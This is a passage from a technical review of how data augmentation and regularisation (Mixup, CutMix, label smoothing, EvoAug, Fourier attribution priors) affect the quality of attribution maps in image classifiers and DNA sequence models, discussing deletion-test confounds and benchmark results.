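To avoid such ghostly double images, *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) cuts a random rectangle out of the dog picture and fills the gap with the same rectangle from the cat picture. For λ = 0.6, the rectangle covers 40% of the area, so in an image of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 142 pixels wide and high. The label is again 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat.

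The loss for this example is −0.6 ln p_dog − 0.4 ln p_cat, which is lowest when the network gives dog a probability of 0.6 and cat 0.4. With a pure dog label, the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in that label. Mixed labels therefore tend to make a network less confident, which matters when comparing deletion curves.

| Method | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends two photographs | Mixed by blending weight |
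| CutMix | Pastes a random rectangle from another photograph | Mixed by area |
| SaliencyMix | Pastes a visually prominent patch, which a separate algorithm finds | Mixed by area |
| RecursiveMix | Pastes in images that were already mixed in the previous batch, so one image can combine more than two photographs | Mixed by area |
| PixMix | Blends one photograph repeatedly with fractals and similar patterns | Unchanged |

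A label based on area can be wrong. If the rectangle from the cat picture contains only sofa, the label still assigns 0.4 to "cat", and training rewards the network for treating a sofa as evidence of a cat. SaliencyMix should produce fewer such labels.

### Higher accuracy, less of the map on the object

In *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023, revised June 2025), Won, Bae and Kim compared all five methods with ordinary training. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50 networks that the methods' inventors had released. They computed maps with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and IBA, which perturbs the network's internal features. The maps covered 2,000 photographs that the networks classified correctly and confidently, with objects filling 10% to 50% of the image.

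The table shows the share of the attribution scores inside the annotated box, averaged over the five attribution methods. The last column leaves out guided backpropagation.

| Training | Accuracy | Share inside the box | Without guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 0.559 | 0.536 |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| SaliencyMix | 78.7% | 0.476 | 0.505 |
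| RecursiveMix | 79.2% | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| PixMix | 77.4% | 0.524 | 0.491 |

Every mixing method raised accuracy and lowered the share of attribution inside the box. But much of the drop comes from the guided backpropagation results, which may not reliably show what a network uses. Without them, the drop for SaliencyMix shrinks from 0.083 to 0.031, and RecursiveMix nearly matches ordinary training. With Grad-CAM alone, RecursiveMix scored higher than ordinary training (0.569 against 0.549).

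A second localisation measure, which averages over many thresholds, fell from 0.326 to between 0.285 and 0.318. Mixup's 0.308 is probably too high, because its entries for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are both 0.272, while no other network in the comparison scored above 0.19 with integrated gradients.

The gains in accuracy are also uneven across classes. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained at least five networks per method on CIFAR-100. With Mixup, the average accuracy of one architecture rose from 78.9% to 80.4%, but accuracy fell on 24 of the 100 classes, and the share of dolphins it recognised fell by almost seven points. Leaving a random 40% of the examples unmixed reduced the number of classes that got worse to 18 and raised average accuracy slightly more.

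### Why box tests had suggested the opposite

Earlier studies had judged maps by weakly supervised localisation, in which a network trained only on class labels has to produce a box around the object. This is the smallest box containing every position where the map exceeds a threshold, for example 15% of its maximum. The box's score is the area it shares with the annotated box divided by the area the two cover together. A score above a set limit, often 0.5, counts as a success.

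Yun and colleagues found that CutMix raised a ResNet-50's success rate on this test from 49.4% to 54.8% on bird photographs and from 46.3% to 47.3% on ImageNet. Mixup slightly lowered both. The ImageNet gain is weak evidence that CutMix improves the maps, because the ImageNet version of the test normally also requires the correct class, and CutMix improved classification by more than two percentage points.

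The test also doesn't account for how high the scores are once they pass the threshold, so wide maps do better on it. Won and colleagues give the example of a Maltese dog. The ordinary network's map had 94% of its scores inside the annotated box but covered only part of the dog, and the overlap between the boxes was 0.38. RecursiveMix produced a wider map, with 74% of the scores inside and an overlap of 0.56, so it did better on the test even though more than a quarter of its scores lay on the background.

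CutMix's advantage also depends on how researchers choose the threshold and other settings. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) tuned every method on the same small set of annotated images and used measures that do not rely on one fixed threshold. CutMix then scored below ordinary training on all three datasets, by an average of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4 points. *Evolving Image Compositions for Feature Representation Learning* (2021) found no real difference on bird photographs with a ResNet-50, at 62.8% with CutMix and 63.0% without it.

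Some later results are more favourable. On birds, *AutoMix* (2021) reports 53.4% for ordinary training, 57.2% for CutMix and 59.3% for PuzzleMix, a method from *Puzzle Mix* (2020) that uses saliency to decide which parts of two images to combine. On ImageNet, *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (2024) found differences of less than a point between no mixing, Mixup, CutMix and several other methods. The results do not consistently favour mixing, and even a large gain could come from wider maps. *ContextMix* (2024), which presents a mixing method for industrial inspection, describes its own maps as the widest of three and says they include some background. Those maps also scored best on a box measure.

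### Networks that tolerate missing patches

Won and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test that removes the lowest-scoring patches first, so a larger area under the curve means a more faithful attribution map.

A network can also score well because it copes with missing patches in general. CutMix replaces part of the object during training, so the network learns to recognise what remains. Yun and colleagues found that networks trained this way made far fewer mistakes than ordinary ones on ImageNet photographs with parts blanked out. This robustness is useful in practice, but it distorts comparisons between networks. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first makes a robust network's map look more faithful than it is, while removing the highest-ranked first makes the same map look less faithful, because the network's confidence falls more slowly.

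To correct for this, Won and colleagues also removed patches in five random orders per image. Their measure, Inter-Model Deletion, is the area for the lowest-first order minus the area for random orders. Löffler and colleagues' deletion tests on time series lacked a similar correction, subtracting the score of a random map. The CIFAR-10 results are for MobileNetV2, and all scores except those for random orders are averages over the five attribution methods.

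| Training | CIFAR-10: lowest first | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: difference | ImageNet: lowest first | ImageNet: random | ImageNet: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.4 | 29.9 | 27.5 | 68.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Mixup | 44.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 68.5 | 18.7 | 49.8 |
| CutMix | 51.8 | 36.2 | 15.7 | 65.4 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| SaliencyMix | 52.4 | 34.5 | 18.0 | 66.3 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| RecursiveMix | 52.3 | 32.8 | 19.5 | 73.8 | 21.2 | 52.6 |
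| PixMix | 64.1 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 76.1 | 27.2 | 48.9 |

All five mixing methods made networks more tolerant of random removal on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training had the best corrected score by a clear margin. On ImageNet, RecursiveMix scored slightly higher than ordinary training, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the other four methods scored lower than ordinary training. The ImageNet comparison uses one released network per method, so its significance tests reflect variation between images, not between training runs.

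The correction changed the conclusion most for PixMix, which had the highest uncorrected score on both datasets but fell below ordinary training after the correction. On CIFAR-10, the other four methods already scored lower than ordinary training before the correction.

### An error in the uncorrected average

The paper lists 63.1 as the ordinary network's uncorrected average on ImageNet, but the five scores in the same row average 68.1. The 68.1 must be right, because subtracting 16.0 from it gives the paper's corrected score of 52.1.

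The mistake affects one of the paper's arguments. Won and colleagues point out that Mixup's uncorrected score of 68.5 is well above 63.1, and that the correction reverses the order. With the right average, Mixup leads by only 0.3 points, so the correction reverses a very small advantage. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.87 between the uncorrected scores and robustness to random removal on ImageNet. With the right average, the correlation falls to about 0.75, based on only six networks. The mistake does not affect the corrected scores.

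### What subtraction does not remove

Subtracting the random curve still leaves robust networks at a disadvantage. Suppose an image has ten patches, and network A recognises the object from one particular patch, while network B can use either of two. A perfect map removes the useful patches last, so both networks keep full confidence for nine of the ten steps and score 0.90. When patches are removed in random order, A averages 0.45 and B averages 0.63. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.45 for A and 0.27 for B, although both maps are perfect.

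Dividing each result by the largest difference any removal order could achieve would give both networks a score of 1. Finding the best order for a real network takes a long search, but an approximation of that order might be good enough for a comparison.

The corrected score also depends on the network's confidence, because the formula subtracts raw outputs. If one network's probabilities are all a fifth lower than another's, its score is also a fifth lower, even if the two maps rank the patches equally well. On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues found that Mixup lowered average confidence by about 0.17 to 0.24. An effect of that size would explain some of the drop in Mixup's corrected score on CIFAR-10, but probably not all of it, because the score fell by more than half.

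Dividing one area by the other, instead of subtracting, cancels any scale factor they share. On CIFAR-10, the ratio is 1.92 for ordinary training and 1.38 for Mixup, so a substantial gap remains. But the ratio penalises occlusion robustness even more than the difference does, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the maps.

Won and colleagues also tried a task in which the irrelevant part of the image is known. The images showed objects pasted into unrelated scenes, such as a dog in a bamboo forest, and each network learned to name either the object or the scene. In the printed examples, the Grad-CAM maps for the scene classifier trained with Mixup concentrated on the object, even though the classifier named the scene correctly. This looks like a failure of the map, but the evidence is a few images with no overall score.

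### Mixed images or mixed labels?

Won and colleagues tested the two parts of Mixup separately to find out which one causes the damage. One version blends the images but uses only the label of the image with the larger weight. The other leaves the image unchanged and mixes only the label.

| Training | CIFAR-10: corrected deletion | ImageNet: corrected deletion | ImageNet: share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
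| Ordinary | 27.5 | 52.1 | 0.559 |
| Mixed images only | 19.0 | 51.1 | 0.534 |
| Mixed labels only | 13.4 | 45.7 | 0.506 |
| Mixup | 12.2 | 49.8 | 0.489 |

Mixing only the labels lowered all three scores more than mixing only the images. On ImageNet, mixed labels harmed the deletion score less when the images were mixed to match. This makes sense because a label of 0.4 cat is wrong for an unmixed photograph of a dog.

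Label smoothing gave similar results. It takes a share α of the label from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, the corrected deletion score fell steadily from 27.5 to 11.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 52.1 to 39.5 on ImageNet. Won and colleagues conclude that more smoothing makes maps less faithful.

Lower confidence could produce the same pattern. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the target for the correct class is 0.55 instead of 1. If a network's output starts at its target and falls to chance, 0.1, once every patch has been removed, the range shrinks from 0.9 to 0.45. This would halve the corrected score on CIFAR-10 to about 13.8, not far above the actual 11.6. On ImageNet, the same rough calculation predicts a larger fall than the one observed. Neither result is therefore good evidence that smoothing damaged the maps. The fall in the localisation score,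 from 0.559 to 0.472, is harder to explain by lower confidence, because the share inside the box does not depend on the overall size of the scores.

Won and colleagues suggest mixing images but not labels where explanations matter, as in medicine. PixMix already does this, and its corrected scores were still lower than those of ordinary training. Leaving labels unmixed also loses much of the gain in accuracy. In Yun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, CutMix reduced the error rate from 16.5% to 14.5%, but only to 15.9% when each image was given only the label of its larger part.

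They also fine-tuned networks for ten epochs to increase the corrected deletion score directly, using Grad-CAM maps. The average score across all five attribution methods rose from 12.2 to 18.3 for Mixup and from 15.7 to 19.1 for CutMix, still well below the score for ordinary training. Because the networks were trained on the same score used to evaluate them, they could also have improved it by becoming less tolerant of random removal.

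### Vision transformers

Won and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ViT-B/16 transformer and TokenMixup, which mixes the pieces of an image, called tokens, inside the network. The horizontal version brings in tokens from another image, and the vertical version reuses the same image's tokens from earlier layers.

| Training | Accuracy | Share inside the box | Corrected deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
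| Ordinary | 81.2% | 0.432 | 34.3 |
| Horizontal | 82.4% | 0.408 | 32.2 |
| Vertical | 82.3% | 0.416 | 33.5 |
| Both | 82.3% | 0.405 | 31.2 |

The losses are small, and for the horizontal version they come almost entirely from Grad-CAM, whose corrected deletion score fell from 33.7 to 25.3. SmoothGrad's score rose slightly with either version alone. The networks with TokenMixup also had 30 extra epochs of fine-tuning, so mixing may not be the only cause of the differences.

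### Studies that found better or different maps

Wang, Liu and Huang (2024), in *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI*, concluded the opposite. They trained image classifiers on the cloud services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, with and without CutMix and PuzzleMix. They then masked each test image so that only the highlighted parts remained, and measured how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less for classifiers trained with either kind of mixing, which they interpret as a sign of better explanations.

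This test has the same problem as uncorrected deletion, and it used no random mask to correct for it. The services' internal workings aren't accessible, so the maps came from a separate ResNet. The better scores may only show that the retrained services performed better on masked images. Eigen-CAM, the attribution method that had done worst, also improved markedly, which is consistent with this explanation.

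Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), in *FMix*, instead measured the size of the maps by adding up the Grad-CAM scores for each CIFAR-10 test image and averaging the totals over five training runs. The average was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix, and the differences were consistent between runs. The measurement doesn't involve removing patches, so occlusion robustness cannot bias it, but the total doesn't show whether a map is right. The paper's own method, FMix, pastes in irregular shapes instead of rectangles.

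Mixing images also does not reliably produce the robustness that accompanies cleaner gradients after adversarial training. Yun and colleagues found that CutMix raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 8% to 31%. *SaliencyMix* (2020) reports a further gain of two points and attributes it partly to a focus on the whole object. But when Harris and colleagues counted the worst result from several attacks, neither Mixup nor CutMix made networks more robust in general.

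### Cutout, random erasing and training on masked inputs

Two simpler methods remove part of a training image and keep its label. Cutout sets a random square to zero, and random erasing fills a region with noise. Both train the network to classify incomplete images, so the images in a deletion test that fills patches in a similar way are more like those it was trained on. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, Cutout with squares a quarter the size of the image raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%. The success rate in the box test rose by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on birds, but this test is still biased towards wide maps.

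In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained language models on masked inputs to make tests that mask part of the input meaningful. They argue that a model's response to an input unlike its training data depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights. For example, if a model has learned to classify single words and a test replaces the word with a mask symbol, the training data never determined the answer, so the test doesn't measure what the model learned about words.

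Their remedy adds a masked copy of every example to each batch, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words or word pieces. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. In a separate test on one of them, it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate when words were missing. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

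Explanations often scored worse after a model was trained on masked copies. Hase and colleagues tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, by picking the best of many random sets of words for each example. Removing these words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in an ordinary model, but only 32 in a model trained on masked copies. They explain that when masked inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to an extreme. They warn against treating the better explanation scores as a reason to choose the ordinary model.

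After a model was trained on masked copies, keeping only the words that integrated gradients ranked highest preserved more of its confidence on all five datasets in the main comparison, which counts as an improvement. On four of them, removing those words also lowered confidence less, which counts as a deterioration. Greater tolerance of missing words would produce both changes even if the maps had stayed the same.

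Training on masked images could make comparisons of mixing methods fairer. If researchers added masked copies to both the ordinary and the mixed training, the two networks should differ less in their robustness to occlusion before any deletion test. Researchers would still need the random-order control, because the networks might not become equally robust. The results would also describe networks trained on masked images, not the ones people now use.

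## Regularisation and augmentation in DNA sequence models

DNA sequence models allow a stricter test of training methods than image classifiers do, because researchers often know some of the positions that an attribution map should highlight. Transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to short motifs of about 6 to 20 bases. Researchers can plant motifs in artificial sequences, look them up in catalogues or measure in the laboratory where a protein binds, then check whether the map highlights those positions. Biologists often train these networks to discover motifs, so a misleading map defeats the purpose even if the predictions are accurate.

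As in other tests with a known answer, the network may have learned to predict the label from other features, so a map that misses the motif could still accurately show what the network uses.

### Equally accurate networks with very different maps

Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, tested how regularisation affects input gradients on artificial DNA. Networks that predicted new sequences better did not necessarily have better maps, but there was no clear trade-off between the two. Well-tuned conventional regularisers did about as well on both measures as manifold mixup, which blends pairs of examples and also the network's internal activations for them. Labelson and colleagues concluded that people who need explanations should not choose a network by its test performance alone.

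A larger study by an overlapping group, *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It used the same kind of artificial sequences as the tests of the gradient correction. Positive sequences contained at least three motifs from a core set of five, and negative sequences contained a different mix. The researchers trained 390 convolutional networks in 26 configurations and kept those with an AUROC of at least 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive sequence above a random negative one.

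They scored each map by its signal-to-noise ratio, the average score at the planted motifs divided by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. The table shows this ratio for input gradients. "Exponential" networks use eˣ instead of ReLU as the first-layer activation. Manifold noise adds noise to internal activations, and spectral-norm regularisation penalises the maximum factor by which each layer's weights can stretch its input.

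| Training | ReLU | ReLU, batch normalisation | Exponential | Exponential, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 1.48 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| Input noise | 0.94 | 0.88 | 2.49 | 2.98 |
| Manifold noise | 0.83 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.79 |
| Mixup | 0.75 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Manifold mixup | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| Spectral norm | 1.57 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 2.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.47 | – | 1.15 | – |

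The average AUROC varied only from 0.973 to 0.983, while the signal-to-noise ratio varied sixfold. The correlation between the two across the 26 configurations was about 0.24. Excluding the weaker networks narrowed the range of AUROC, which tends to lower a correlation, so accuracy may be more closely related to map quality when it varies widely. But among networks that are all accurate, accuracy is not much help in finding the best maps.

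Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, give a likely reason why accurate DNA sequence models can still produce noisy attribution maps. A network can fit noise in its training data and still predict new sequences well, but the function it learns can become rough on a small scale, which makes its gradients unstable.

Changing the first activation function improved the ratio in all 13 matched comparisons. With ordinary training, it added about 0.95, more than any regulariser did. Suppose a first-layer filter outputs 1 for a partial match and 4 for a full motif. ReLU keeps their ratio at 4 to 1, but the exponential turns them into 2.7 and 54.6, a ratio of about 20 to 1. As a result, chance partial matches in the background have much less influence.

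Input noise helped in three of the four settings, which agrees with the protein study. The exception, ReLU with batch normalisation, is uncertain because only four ordinary networks in that group met the AUROC requirement. Manifold mixup did worse than ordinary training in every setting. Majdandzic and colleagues fixed the strength of each regulariser instead of tuning it, so this result doesn't contradict Labelson and colleagues.

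The poor result for adversarial training is more surprising, since the same method gave nearly perfect gradients on artificial proteins. The scoring may be partly responsible, because a measure based on the ten worst peaks outside the motifs can penalise sparse maps, which adversarial training tends to produce. Suppose two maps each average 1 at the motifs and have 150 other positions. One map has ten false peaks of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its ratio is 1. The other has a score of 0.6 at all 150 positions, so its ratio is 1.67, although it places nine times as much attribution outside the motifs.

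### Choosing a network by the consistency of its maps

With real data, nobody can calculate this signal-to-noise ratio. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs no known answer. Their reasoning was that real motifs recur in many sequences, whereas noise differs from one sequence to the next. They proposed two measures:

- The k-mer measure takes the top-scoring tenth of positions in each sequence and counts the six-base words found there. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies and those in the sequences as a whole. If the map keeps highlighting the same motifs, a few words dominate and the divergence is high.
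- The k-attr-mean measure first subtracts the mean score at each position, the correction for arbitrary gradients described earlier. It averages the scores over three neighbouring positions and records the direction of the result, meaning the relative scores of the four bases. Recurring motifs produce clusters of similar directions, and the measure compares these clusters with a blurred version of the same distribution.

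Across the 26 configurations, the signal-to-noise ratio has a correlation of 0.83 with k-attr-mean and 0.38 with the k-mer measure. But most of the 0.83 reflects the gap between the two activation functions. The correlation with k-attr-mean is 0.64 among the exponential networks alone and only about 0.1 among the ReLU networks, so someone choosing between ReLU networks should not rely heavily on k-attr-mean. These figures are for averages over several training runs, and individual networks may behave differently.

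Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network that always relied on the same artefact would score well. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many.

They also applied the measures to 26 existing networks that predict how accessible stretches of human DNA are to proteins. The most accurate network's predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements, but its k-attr-mean was 0.257. The most consistent network had a k-attr-mean of 0.613 and a correlation of 0.557. Twelve pairs of networks differed only in their activation function. The network with the exponential activation had more consistent maps, as measured by k-attr-mean, in all twelve pairs and was more accurate in nine.

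### EvoAug: editing sequences as evolution does

Image augmentations such as cropping have few equivalents for DNA, where changing a single base can abolish a binding site. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoAug*, nevertheless trained networks on randomly edited sequences and kept the original labels. They based the edits on changes that occur in evolution, and also added numerical noise.

| Edit | What happens to the sequence | What the network learns to treat as unimportant |
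|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Random bases replace 5% or 15% of the originals | Individual bases |
| Deletion | A stretch of up to 30 bases disappears, and random DNA fills the ends | The distance between motifs |
| Insertion | Up to 20 or 30 random bases go in at a random point | The distance between motifs |
| Translocation | The sequence splits in two and the parts change places | The order of motifs |
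| Inversion | The reverse complement, the matching sequence on the opposite strand, replaces one stretch | The direction of a motif |
| Reverse complement | The same change applies to the whole sequence | Which strand the network reads |
| Gaussian noise | Random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3 are added to the zeros and ones | Small numerical changes |

The original label can easily be wrong for the edited sequence. If 15% of bases change, a ten-base motif stays intact only about 20% of the time, and if 5% change, about 60%. Deletions damage motifs less often. Removing 15 bases from a sequence of 600 damages a particular ten-base motif only about 4% of the time. But some pairs of proteins bind only when their motifs are a certain distance apart, and a deletion between the motifs can change that distance and prevent binding.

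Lee and colleagues therefore trained the network on edited sequences first, then fine-tuned it on the unaltered ones for five epochs at a tenth of the initial learning rate. Fine-tuning lets the network unlearn patterns from the edited sequences that do not hold in the real data.

The method improved the accuracy of Basset, which predicts DNA accessibility in 161 human cell types and tissues; DeepSTARR, which predicts how strongly stretches of fly DNA boost gene activity; and networks trained to predict where particular proteins bind. Combinations of edits worked best for Basset and DeepSTARR. The gains in predicting protein binding were larger when training data were scarce.

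The edits also led more of the Basset network's first-layer filters to match motifs in the JASPAR catalogue, and made the matches closer. Random mutation had a particularly strong effect.

Before fine-tuning, networks trained with mutation and noise were poor at predicting the effects of single-base changes in 15 regulatory regions, because such training teaches a network that single bases hardly matter. Attribution maps measure much the same sensitivity, so these augmentations could reduce background noise in the maps simply by weakening the network's response everywhere. After fine-tuning, these networks predicted the effects better than ordinary ones, which suggests that the second stage restored sensitivity where it was needed.

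### How much EvoAug improves the maps

Lee and colleagues compared the attribution maps by eye and found clearer motifs and less noise. *EvoAug-TF* (Yu, Muthukumar and Koo, 2024), a version of the method for other software, measured the difference with DeepSTARR. It used the 500 sequences with the highest measured activity for each of two types of gene promoter. The input gradients of networks trained with edits had significantly higher k-attr-mean scores.

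In a second test, they shifted each sequence by up to 30 bases, computed a map and shifted the map back. They repeated this 20 times and measured how much the realigned maps differed. EvoAug reduced this variation for input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a method that compares the input with a set of reference sequences.

This is better evidence than a visual comparison, but the shift test favours EvoAug because the network was trained on similar shifts through translocation. The variation score also appears to depend on the overall size of the attribution scores, in which case a network with smaller gradients would look more stable. Neither test shows whether the highlighted positions are the ones the network uses.

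The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret. DeepSTARR predicted better when trained on a quarter of the data with edited sequences than when trained on all of the data without edits.

### Why editing DNA may work better than mixing images

Mixing photographs usually raised accuracy but put less of the attribution on the object. With EvoAug, both accuracy and the available measures of map quality improved. Several differences could explain this:

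- EvoAug keeps the original label, whereas Mixup and CutMix blend labels. In Won and colleagues' experiments, blending labels accounted for more of the apparent damage than blending images.
- Random DNA is a plausible background for a motif. Two superimposed photographs, or a rectangle of sofa pasted onto a dog, look much less like the images a classifier normally receives.
- Many motifs still work after a small shift, so the edits often teach the network something true, whereas Mixup's blended labels describe nothing in the world.
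- EvoAug ends with training on unaltered data.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has tested them separately. The studies also used different measurements. Won and colleagues used annotated boxes and a deletion test with a random-order control, while Yu and colleagues measured consistency and stability. EvoAug might do less well on a corrected deletion test, and mixed images might do better on a measure of consistency. Mixing does not seem harmful in itself, because ordinary Mixup barely changed the signal-to-noise ratio in most of the artificial DNA experiments.

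One way to reduce wrong labels is to augment the data with natural variants from related species instead of random edits. Natural selection tends to remove changes that destroy an important function, so the original label is more likely to be correct for these variants. Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024), in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, replaced each fly sequence during training with the corresponding sequence from one of 136 related species. With this augmentation and fine-tuning, the correlation between DeepSTARR's predictions and the measurements rose from 0.661 to 0.689 for one promoter type and from 0.741 to 0.779 for the other. Fine-tuning alone did not produce the same gain. The study's main results concern accuracy, so they do not show that natural variants improve attribution maps more than random edits do.

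### The Fourier attribution prior

EvoAug affects attribution maps only indirectly. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) instead constrains the map directly, by adding a penalty to the loss for attribution that jumps up and down from one base to the next. Motifs span several neighbouring bases, so these jumps are probably noise.

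A Fourier transform splits the scores along a sequence into waves of different frequencies. Let m̂ᵢ be the share of the total wave strength at frequency i. The penalty is

1 − Σ wᵢm̂ᵢ,

where wᵢ = 1 up to a limit T and wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) above it. The limit corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, 6 or 7 bases, which is about 150 waves in a sequence of 1,000 bases. If 80% of the strength lies below the limit and 20% lies 32 steps above it, where the weight is 1/3, the penalty is 1 − 0.8 − 0.2/3 = 0.13. Because the shares always add up to 1, the network cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the whole map.

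Tseng and colleagues penalised input gradients during training but judged the results with DeepSHAP, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to one attribution method. The table covers networks that predict whether a protein binds to DNA or, for K562 cells, whether the DNA is accessible. Similarity measures how closely the maps agree between networks trained from different random starts. Peak overlap measures how well the highest-scoring bases coincide with the regions of about 200 bases where the experiment detected activity, and a perfect score is 1.

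| Data | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: Fourier | Similarity: ordinary | Similarity: Fourier | Peak overlap: ordinary | Peak overlap: Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 95.6 | 134.3 | 0.595 | 0.616 |
| GATA2 | 85.5% | 86.2% | 105.8 | 140.5 | 0.608 | 0.617 |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 107.0 | 129.0 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| K562 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 121.1 | 197.5 | 0.587 | 0.594 |

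The accuracies are the best of 30 training runs, and the gains are small but consistent. Similarity between runs rose by 21% to 63%. Some of that increase may come from smoothing alone, because broad peaks overlap more easily than narrow ones. In networks that predict the experimental signal at every base, similarity rose by only 6% to 22%, but peak overlap improved more, by 0.02 to 0.07.

The clearest evidence about location comes from simulated sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, where the penalty raised the share of attribution inside the motifs from 22% to 66%. On real data for Nanog, a motif-finding program recovered two known motifs from the penalised network's maps that it had missed in the ordinary network's maps.

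The one fall in peak overlap in the table may not be a failure, because Tseng and colleagues found motifs of other relevant proteins in the highlighted regions outside the peaks. Those motifs can help a network that gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole sequence, even though the overlap measure counts highlighting them as an error.

### Comparison with weight decay and other penalties

Weight decay can also improve accuracy while making attribution maps worse. For SPI1, it improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but it lowered peak overlap from 0.595 to 0.585, while the Fourier penalty raised it to 0.616. Tseng and colleagues call weight decay's effect on interpretability severe, which seems too strong for a fall of 0.01, although other measures of the map worsened too.

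The smoothness and sparsity penalties of Erion and colleagues at first matched the Fourier penalty's peak overlap (0.616 and 0.619) but made predictions worse. After Tseng and colleagues tuned the two penalties for accuracy, peak overlap fell to 0.601 and 0.597, and predictions were still slightly worse. This is probably because a smoothness penalty penalises every rise and fall at a motif's edges, and a sparsity penalty favours using few motifs. The Fourier penalty can stay near zero for a map with many motifs, as long as the transitions are gradual.

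Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the penalty stops a network from relying on the overall proportion of G and C bases. This proportion often differs between active and inactive DNA, so it helps prediction but gives no information about motifs. They simulated sequences in which the positive class had up to four percentage points more G and C in the background. The penalised network's map showed much less of this background pattern.

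However, they measured reliance on G and C from the attribution scores, and the penalty may have changed those scores without changing the model's decision. Changing the background bases would test this reliance directly.

### Planted variants and decoys

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tried to measure the quality of attribution maps on real genomes. They trained networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants. They compared attribution methods rather than training methods, but their tests would work for either.

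To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many appeared in the top 1% of scores. To measure precision, they added a decoy for every real variant by shuffling its values between people. If the top 100 variants include 20 decoys, about 20 of the 80 real ones are probably uninformative too, which gives a precision of 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. They also trained ten networks to see how much the scores varied.

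Of the three methods, plain input gradients had the best balance of precision and recall. Their precision was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for integrated gradients and 0.85 for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad's noise averaging. Input gradients found 99% of the variants that need only one copy to affect height. Integrated gradients found 39% of them without noise averaging and 99% with it.

The baseline may explain much of this difference. It was the most common version of each variant, and only 10–14% of people carried these artificial variants, so everyone else contributed a score of zero with integrated gradients. Adding noise moves every input away from the baseline and removes these zeros. The advantage of integrated gradients on artificial proteins therefore does not extend to all genetic data.

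No method did well on variants that matter only in combination, where recall was about 0.2. Scores typically varied between training runs by 38% to 46% of their average, so the details of a ranking from a single network are unreliable.

### When the map misses a motif because the network does

Such checks are still rare. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% relied on a single interpretation method and nearly half validated the results by eye. They then tested five methods on three large DNA models, fine-tuned to predict where five proteins bind. The average rank correlation between any two methods' scores was below 0.4. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, the maps almost never highlighted the known binding sites.

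Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, reached a different conclusion after training their own networks for the same five proteins. They first calculated how much a map would overlap a motif by chance. If a motif of length L and a window of the same length are both placed at random in a sequence of length N, the window covers an average share L/(N − L + 1) of the motif. For a 19-base motif in a 512-base sequence, this is 3.8%. Real motifs cluster near the middle of the sequences, which raises the figure to 7.0%. The table gives the chance level adjusted for this clustering, and the networks' average output for real binding sequences and for random DNA.

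| Protein | Share of motif recovered | Chance level | Output: real sequences | Output: random DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
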